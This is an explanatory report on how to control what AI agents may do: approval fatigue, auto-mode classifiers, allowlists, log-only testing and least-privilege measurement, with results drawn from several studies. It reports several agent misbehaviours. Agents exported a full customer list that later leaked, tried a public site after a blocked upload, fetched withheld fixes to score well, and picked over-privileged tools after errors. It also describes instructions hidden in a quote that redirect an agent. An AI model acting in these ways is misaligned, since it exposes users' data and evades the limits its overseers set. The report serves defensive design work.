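Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, propose a compromise called ConLeash. When an agent tries to email a brochure, for example, ConLeash offers the user approvals of different breadth, each limited to certain files and recipients. Later calls within the approved limits run without a prompt, and calls outside them prompt the user again. The researchers replayed 50 real agent sessions in which they had identified 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them, and "Always Allow" on a tool caught none. The researchers defined the limits used in the test,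 which favors their system, but "Always Allow" would catch none under any limits because it never prompts the user again.

At Acme, ConLeash's approach would let an approver accept "price requests to partner.example with an item name and nothing else". Someone has to define the acceptable item names, or the agent could put an address in that field. ConLeash uses a language model to classify calls, which took 4.69 seconds per call in the tests and sometimes gave inconsistent results.

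### Sixty calls to twelve hosts

Exact approval can require a person to review many calls. Suppose the agent makes 60 external calls to 12 hosts in one session, and 40 of those calls go to just three hosts. Acme could review these three in advance and add them to its list, which would make them internal under the working definition even though other companies run them. A person would then have to approve only the remaining 20 calls, which go to 9 hosts.

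| Setting | Prompts | Calls that run without their own prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each call | 60 | 0 |
| Approve each host once | 12 | 48 |
| List 3 hosts, then approve each remaining call | 20 | 40 |
| List 3 hosts, then approve each remaining host once | 9 | 51 |

Approving each call takes time and attention. At 30 seconds each, 60 prompts would take half an hour, and the employee might have finished the task sooner without the agent. Approving each host once removes 48 of those prompts, but the employee no longer sees what the agent sends after its first request to that host, which is how the customer list got out.

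Listing the three busy hosts also lets 40 calls through without a prompt, but someone has reviewed those hosts beforehand and can restrict each to certain methods and paths. An unusual call that fits those restrictions could still go unnoticed. For Acme, the setting with exact approval and 20 prompts looks like the best of the four. The nine-prompt setting saves only slightly more than five minutes and lets another 11 calls through without a prompt, all to hosts that nobody has reviewed.

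Fixed limits can remove many approval prompts. A sandbox lets an agent work freely within set boundaries, so it needs approval only to cross one. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code. That figure covers all coding work, where many prompts concern local files and commands, so it doesn't predict how many prompts about outside APIs would disappear. Narrow task policies can also limit prompts. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions that needed approval.

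### How carefully people read requests

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention as requests accumulate. Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful person would approve too, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Testing whether users catch harmful commands requires deliberately including some in the prompts.

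Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command in a permission prompt. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

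The testers worked in a test environment on somebody else's project, where a mistake would not have harmed them, and people guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative it was testing. But 13.6% is far below anything Acme could call reliable, and the setting alone would not easily explain why the rate fell over the session. An Acme employee who had to approve 60 calls would reach the range where testers caught one dangerous command in 20.

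*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit among people doing their own work. Of the 203 developers surveyed, all of whom use coding agents, 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the seven kinds of action, the share was highest, at 36%, for access to the internet, external APIs or connected tools, the kind of call that Acme's rule leaves to human judgment. It was 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files.

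Neither careful code review nor knowledge of the risks seemed to make developers much more careful about approvals. Among developers who carefully reviewed most of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some kind of action without a close look. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, compared with 43% among those who didn't. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

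For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These are self-reports and probably overstate how careful people are. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference, which is an argument against products that turn several approvals of a host into a permanent rule.

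Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions, though. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of travel and email tasks that included 7 actions beyond its assigned task, such as reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. A second saw only the actions a model flagged, and a third wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

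| Group | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Approved what a model flagged | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model flagged all 7 unrequested actions, but people still approved nearly half of them. Those who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. The experiment doesn't show why they were more lenient, though having written rules may have made them feel protected. A traveler might also welcome some of the actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and with only 18 actions, people had little time to grow tired.

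So the fifth premise is often false. Acme can still improve the odds by making requests rarer and easier to judge. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code less often waved through several of the riskiest kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to customer data. Having something concrete to examine may help. For an API call, Acme's software could compute a summary from the saved request:

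```
POST   partner.example/v1/quotes
New    First request that sends this host a body
Sends  214 customer records: name, address, balance
Task   "Compare packaging suppliers"

[Refuse]   [Show full request]   [Send once]
```

Only a very inattentive employee would approve sending the customer list to an outside endpoint when the task was to buy envelopes. The approval summary has to come from the request and the employee's original instruction, without any text written by the agent, because the agent might describe the list as "details for a quote". OpenAI's warning about unverified links similarly shows users what is at stake.

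### Classifier review

Claude Code's auto mode replaces the human approver with a classifier. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal sessions start in this mode on every plan as of version 2.1.283. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary, which might mislead it into a bad decision, or tool results, where injected instructions usually arrive.

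The review has two stages. A quick yes-or-no check errs toward blocking, and a slower check that reasons about the action reconsiders whatever the quick one flagged. Anthropic published these error rates for the original version:

| Test set | Error | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
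| 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data | Attempt allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but lets more harmful actions through. The middle row covers only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the code's history. Host-wide approval likewise wrongly extends a user's consent from something small to something large.

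Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also put exfiltration in a category that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The overlap between its decisions and the testers' is informative:

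| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

People stopped 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, while auto mode stopped 800 of the 910 that people approved. Acme would therefore gain much more from adding a classifier check to calls that people approve than from adding human review to calls that a classifier approves, at least for commands as plainly dangerous as these.

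Classifiers do much worse when the danger isn't obvious. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents 128 operations tasks with deliberately vague requests. One request was to delete old experiment files, with no mention of whose. When an agent tried to delete a colleague's files, the permission checker approved it. In the original runs, Claude Code's checker allowed 13 of 24 actions outside the intended scope (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones (37%). OpenAI's Codex allowed 93% of out-of-scope actions, and Qwen Code allowed 80%.

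The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, such as files in the development area that belong to the current user. They had the checkers judge the same actions with and without this sentence:

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

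Switching to stronger models had not reliably helped, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that nobody had told the checker. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the scope stated, none attempted an out-of-scope action. However, the sentences stating the scope came from the benchmark's answer key, and an employee's own description of a task would be less complete. The tests also did not include attackers trying to get past the checkers.

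Verdicts can also change when a checker judges the same action again. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 actions under the original requests three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. This is a good reason to keep Acme's list of hosts as a fixed rule and use a classifier as an additional check on calls that leave the company. Employees can improve both by stating limits in the task: "Get envelope prices from partner.example. Don't send it anything about our customers."

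### Ask or deny when nobody is watching

Suppose Acme runs its agent at 2 a.m. to prepare the day's payment reminders. If a call to an unlisted host needs approval, the agent may wait until someone arrives at work. Acme could instead have such calls denied immediately. Claude Code does this in dontAsk mode, refusing any call that would otherwise prompt the user.

The case for immediate denial is that an unanswered request blocks the call anyway. Denying it at once lets the agent move on to other work, and the first employee in the morning doesn't face a queue of 40 requests that they are likely to approve unread. Someone can then decide whether to add the host to the list when they have time to find out who runs it, without the pressure of a stalled job. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues for fixed limits on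 an agent's files and network access rather than relying only on permission prompts and the model's own safeguards.

The argument for asking a human is that nobody can foresee every legitimate call. If a customer's invoice portal moves to a new address, strict denial leaves that customer's work undone every night until someone investigates. Administrators tired of such failures may add broad wildcards, which would be worse than a few approvals. Asking doesn't have to stop the job either. TAP immediately gives the agent a transaction number, so it can work on something else and check back for an answer.

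An agent can also respond to a denial by trying another route. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked that attempt. An unattended agent needs a limit on such persistence. After 3 blocked actions in a row or 20 in total, auto mode hands control back to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

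Acme should deny the overnight job's calls by default and record each refused call, so that an employee can write a narrow rule for it the next day. OpenShell's policy advisor already works roughly this way, keeping a call blocked while the proposed rule awaits review. If somebody is on duty to read them, Acme can queue for individual approval the requests it expects to need, such as reminders through api.mailer.example.

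Every queued request needs an expiry time, after which the system must refuse it. A request can become wrong while it waits, even if its contents stay the same. If the agent drafts a reminder at 2 a.m. and the customer pays at 8, an employee who approves the reminder at 9 will demand money that Acme has already received. TAP's default expiry of one hour would have discarded the request by 3 a.m. Acme could allow longer if its software checked the invoice again just before sending the reminder.

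## Testing a policy and measuring excess permission

A policy can allow calls that no task needs, and everyday use won't reveal the problem. Write *A* for the set of calls a policy allows without approval, and *N* for the set of calls that the agent's tasks need. The policy's excess permission is

*A* \ *N*

or the calls in *A* that are not in *N*. The opposite error, *N* \ *A*, consists of needed calls that the policy holds or refuses.

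Acme can work out *A* from its policy, but no document lists *N*. The usual substitute for *N* is the log of calls the agent has made. The log omits needed calls that haven't come up yet and includes calls the agent didn't need to make.

### Nine permissions used out of 40

Suppose Acme's original rule gives the agent 40 combinations of host, method and path, and the agent used 9 of them last month. Before removing the other 31, Acme's engineers ask the owners of the APIs what each combination is for:

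| Combinations | Number | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used and needed | 8 | Looking up an invoice | Keep |
| Used but not needed | 1 | Exporting all customers to find one address | Remove |
| Unused, for work the agent never does | 18 | Issuing refunds | Remove |
| Unused, for rare tasks | 6 | Preparing year-end statements | Keep for those tasks |
| Unused, purpose unclear | 7 | An old reporting path | Require approval |

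The excess is therefore between 19 and 26 combinations, depending on the seven unclear ones. Based on the log alone, the excess would have been 31, and the customer export would have counted as needed.

A month of logs is not enough to show that a permission is unnecessary. If a task comes up at random about once every three months, the chance that it doesn't appear in a given month is e^(−1/3), or 72%. Over a year, the chance falls to about 2%. Tasks tied to the calendar are harder to catch, because a log from June won't show an agent preparing year-end statements.

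Acme's policy requires approval for any call it doesn't already allow, so removing a needed combination usually results in one extra approval request. Removing one is more disruptive for the overnight job, because the policy denies that job's unlisted calls.

Even the eight combinations Acme keeps grant some excess permission. Read access to /v1/customers/* covers every customer, although last month's tasks may have involved only 60.

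### Log-only mode

In log-only mode, software evaluates a policy on real calls and records the verdicts without acting on them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how to apply this mode to a single rule or to the whole policy engine on the AgentCore gateway. Acme should test single rules, because the rest of the policy then stays in force. When the whole engine is in log-only mode, the gateway no longer blocks any calls, including those that existing rules forbid.

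The gateway counts the requests that a log-only rule would have decided differently. According to AWS, if that count stays at zero, enforcing the rule won't block current traffic.

For Acme, a zero could be misleading. Suppose it adds a narrow permit rule in log-only mode while the old, broad permit rule is still active. The broad rule already allows every call that the narrow one would, so the count stays at zero however many calls the narrow rule leaves out. To see what narrowing would block, Acme has to test a forbid rule that covers everything it plans to remove. Here is one for the billing API:

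```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Web___http_request",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"ACME-GATEWAY-ARN"
)
when { context.input.host == "api.acme.example" }
unless {
  (context.input.method == "GET" &&
   context.input.path like "/v1/invoices/*") ||
  (context.input.method == "POST" &&
   context.input.path == "/v1/invoices/search")
};
```

Once the results look right, Acme should replace the broad permit rule with narrow ones and delete this test rule, since an enforced forbid rule would also override approvals.

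According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, the service analyzes a new rule together with all existing ones before creating it. This can catch conflicts between rules, but it can't show Acme which calls a task needs.

### Fitting rules to the task

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model to work in teams of agents, whose web requests went through an egress proxy with rules on host, path and method. The proxy has an audit mode that logs the requests it would deny but blocks nothing. Acme could group such a log by host, method and path, then write a narrow rule for each destination that a task needs.

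The training also showed why a list of useful hosts isn't enough. In some tasks, the agents had to fix a bug in an open-source program whose fix was already public. The researchers removed the fix from the files they supplied, but in one audit, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the program or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

Blocking GitHub would not have solved this for every task. Go programs get their components from a public package site, so the agent needs access to it, but the site also serves later versions of the program the agent is supposed to fix, which contain the answer. Zarov and colleagues therefore deny requests for that program and its copies before a broader rule allows the package site.

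At Acme, the agent that chases invoices needs customers' addresses from crm.acme.example. The agent that compares suppliers' quotes doesn't need them, and it reads text written by outsiders. If both agents share a list of allowed hosts, an instruction hidden in a quote could make the quote agent look up customers.

Permissions can also change during a task. In the Avalon-M1 system, setup software downloads what it needs under a broad policy, and the proxy switches to a stricter one before the agent's first command. The proxy also closes every connection that the setup software opened, so the agent can't use them.

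### Replay tests and calls that must fail

A replay test runs recorded calls through a new policy to see what would change. Agent Assembly's *Enforce an egress policy* documents a simulator that reads a file of past calls and counts how many the policy would allow, deny or hold for approval. Acme could run this test automatically whenever someone edits the policy.

In the documentation's example, the policy lists api.openai.com and *.githubusercontent.com. The simulator correctly denies a call to evil.example.com, but it also denies one to raw.githubusercontent.com, which the live proxy would allow. The simulator compares host names exactly, while the proxy supports wildcards. A replay is reliable only if it uses the same matching code as the live check.

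A policy that allowed everything would pass a replay of ordinary calls, so the test also needs calls that the policy must not allow. Acme's set could start with the eight calls used earlier to compare matching methods, then add these for the narrowed policy:

```
GET    api.acme.example:8443/v1/invoices/8841        allow
GET    crm.acme.example:443/v1/customers/4417        allow
DELETE api.acme.example:8443/v1/invoices/8841        deny
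POST   api.acme.example:8443/v1/refunds              ask
POST   code.example:443/stranger/notes               ask
GET    code.example:443/acme/../stranger/notes       ask
POST   mail.acme.example:443/v1/send                 ask
```

Acme should test the running system too, since a correct policy file doesn't help if the firewall is off. Davidovich and colleagues do this before every run of their coding agents. Automated probes check that each restriction blocks what it should and that permitted operations still work. Other probes try to get around the restrictions with nested shells, numeric addresses and unusual ports. If a required probe fails, the software discards the sandbox and builds a new one.

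### Coding agents under a fixed allowlist

Davidovich and colleagues also measured how a strict policy affects coding agents. They gave 12 agents 89 command-line tasks, three times each, at three levels of restriction. The strictest level limited the network to a fixed list of 205 domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Every agent's success rate fell under this policy, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

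Replays predicted where the losses would fall. The researchers first ran each task's reference solution, a known set of working steps, under the strictest policy:

| Result of the replay | Tasks | Agents' success without restrictions | Agents' success under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference solution still worked | 50 | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| The researchers had to write a new solution | 32 | 70.3% | 54.5% |

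No permitted solution existed for the other seven tasks.

The experiment also shows that a log can include access that tasks don't need. The reference solutions used 30 outside domains, but only 9 were on the list. An administrator who copied every domain from a log of those solutions would have added the other 21. Yet the network limit alone made only one task impossible, because agents could usually find an equivalent file on a listed site.

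Finding another route takes effort, though. In trials where the network policy blocked something, it blocked 10.5 requests on average. Replaying old calls can't show this, because they don't include what the agent would try after being blocked.

These results don't isolate the effect of the network list, since the strictest level changed three things at once. They also don't show that the list was safe. It included gist.github.com and *.amazonaws.com, where an attacker could have an account.

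### Agents that use more power than they need

In the customer export in Acme's log, an agent chose a more powerful call than its task required. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents for this behavior in 544 scenarios, each with six simulated tools. Each tool could complete the task, but three had more power than necessary. In one scenario, an agent enrolling a student could use an advisor's form or an administrator's tool that bypassed the usual checks. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, but a second call would have succeeded.

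The researchers measured how often an agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Across 11 models, the rate ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Six models exceeded 30%. Errors were a major trigger. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in 5 scenarios. In 13 scenarios it used one after a single ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 it used one after two had failed.

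Rules written from logs can end up allowing an agent's workarounds. If a customer lookup fails and the agent exports the whole list instead, the log records a successful export, and the new rules may permit it permanently. Acme can avoid some of these cases by having http_request retry GET requests after a temporary error. It shouldn't automatically retry orders or payments, because the first attempt may have gone through.

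Telling agents to use the least powerful tool reduced their use of unnecessarily powerful ones, but the instruction worked less well once tools began to fail. Training on similar scenarios worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary use to 27.0% with little change in its general abilities. The training and test scenarios had the same design, so the improvement may be smaller on real APIs. General safety training was unreliable, and one model's use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7% after it learned to refuse harmful requests.

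Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a cheaper remedy on the same scenarios. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10", and tested eight models with and without an instruction to use the least privilege. The labels alone helped Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, the most:

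| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

"Too early" means before trying all three ordinary tools. The labels halved the figure for using a powerful tool too early, but barely changed how often the agent finished without one. The agent tended to try each ordinary tool once and then use a powerful one, although a simple retry would have worked. The instruction told it to retry, which probably explains much of the difference.

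The labels' content mattered. When Parkinson and colleagues added irrelevant response times in the same format, early use of powerful tools didn't fall significantly on any model. Acme could easily label its own tools, as long as outsiders can't edit the labels. Even with both measures, this model used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios, so Acme still needs a policy that blocks calls the agent shouldn't make.

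### What a defense would have allowed

An agent's log can't show whether a policy would have stopped a call the agent never made. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) therefore submits such calls directly to the defense. It takes tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Progent, and generates both necessary and unnecessary calls for each task.

In one task, the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a scheduled rent payment to 1,200. The same tool could also redirect the user's Spotify payment to an attacker, which the task doesn't require. A defense that checks only the tool's name must either allow both calls or block both.

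Ajar reports two scores. Sufficiency is the share of needed calls that the defense allows, averaged over tasks. Leakage is the share of unneeded calls that it allows, weighted by harm:

leakage = (total weight of unneeded calls allowed) / (total weight of unneeded calls tested)

Each unneeded call has a weight of 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on its potential harm. An unnecessary read counts 1, while an irreversible action that affects money or other people counts 27. Suppose Acme tests one unneeded call at each level, for a total weight of 40. A policy that wrongly allows only the read leaks 1/40 of that weight, or 2.5%, while one that wrongly allows only the most harmful call leaks 27/40, or 67.5%.

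The researchers tested five defenses on 97 tasks with 10,471 tests. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the defenses' decisions, along with two simple lists for comparison:

| Defense | Leakage | Sufficiency | AgentDojo attacks it would permit | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of needed tools, any arguments | 35.5% | 100% | 99 of 609 | Not tested |
| List of exact arguments from the answer key | 0.2% | 91% | 1 of 609 | Not tested |
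| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96% | 25 of 609 | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70% | 16 of 609 | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90% | 34 of 609 | None |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 72% | 46 of 609 | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 74 of 581 | −3.4 points |

(Permission Assistant uses a model to judge each call. AC4A has a model write an access policy for each task.)

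Progent and AC4A leaked similar amounts, but AC4A prevented the agent from completing about a third of its tasks, while Progent prevented none. A policy that looks strict can therefore block the wrong calls. The order of the middle four rows means little, because AC4A's leakage varied from 9.6% to 13.6% over three identical runs.

Auto mode's higher leakage is a clearer difference, though the test may exaggerate it. Sharma and colleagues made the agent propose each call by putting an instruction in the system prompt. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, so it may also have treated some system prompt instructions as permission.

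Progent's policy updates helped more in Ajar than in the attack tests. Without them, leakage rose from 10.3% to about 16%, while sufficiency hardly changed. But the updates also led Progent, in 16 cases, to refuse a legitimate call after one valid order of steps, though it had allowed the same call after another order.

AgentDojo's predefined checks confirm only 27% of Ajar's labels. The rest depend on Ajar's own rules about what a task needs. Those rules count a valid solution as excess if it uses a tool missing from the reference solution.

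### Rules by hand, by model or from logs

Acme's original rule, like the list of needed tools, leaves most arguments unchecked. Ajar's results suggest that adding conditions on arguments could remove much of the excess permission. Broad limits, such as a ban on deleting invoices, don't depend on the task, so people can write them by hand. Exact rules for every task would take much more work, and even Ajar's list of exact arguments, written from the answer key, blocked some needed calls.

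A model can draft task rules quickly, but the choice of model matters. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Sonnet 5, sufficiency fell for all four defenses tested with both models. The same model can also produce different rules from the same request, so Acme should test each draft before using it.

Several systems learn rules from logs. *AgentGuardian* (2026) infers from an agent's past runs which inputs each tool should accept and in what order the agent should call the tools. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) trains a small program to choose the fewest tools for each of six types of task. The program loses some reward when it exposes unneeded tools, and much more when a safety check has to block a call. It can only expose or hide whole tools. With either method, someone should first remove unnecessary and malicious calls from the log, or the system may learn to permit them.

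The percentages in these experiments won't carry over to Acme. Coding agents download software from many sites, while Acme's agent mostly calls two known APIs. The tool-choice scenarios made every ordinary tool fail on its first use, which real APIs rarely do. The models are also older than today's best, and the strongest ones tested already chose powerful tools less often. Two findings should carry over better because they don't depend on the benchmark's details. Rules that don't check arguments still permit a lot, and errors make agents more likely to use broader access.

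The benchmarks also had answer keys, which Acme would have to write for itself. It could record a successful run of each routine task and have the API's owner cross out any unnecessary calls. The remaining calls must pass, and copies with one argument changed, such as the customer number or the recipient, must fail. Some of the altered calls will get through at first because Acme's narrowed policy still lets the agent read any customer's record. Only a rule for the specific task, or the customer database itself, can block a request for the wrong customer's record.
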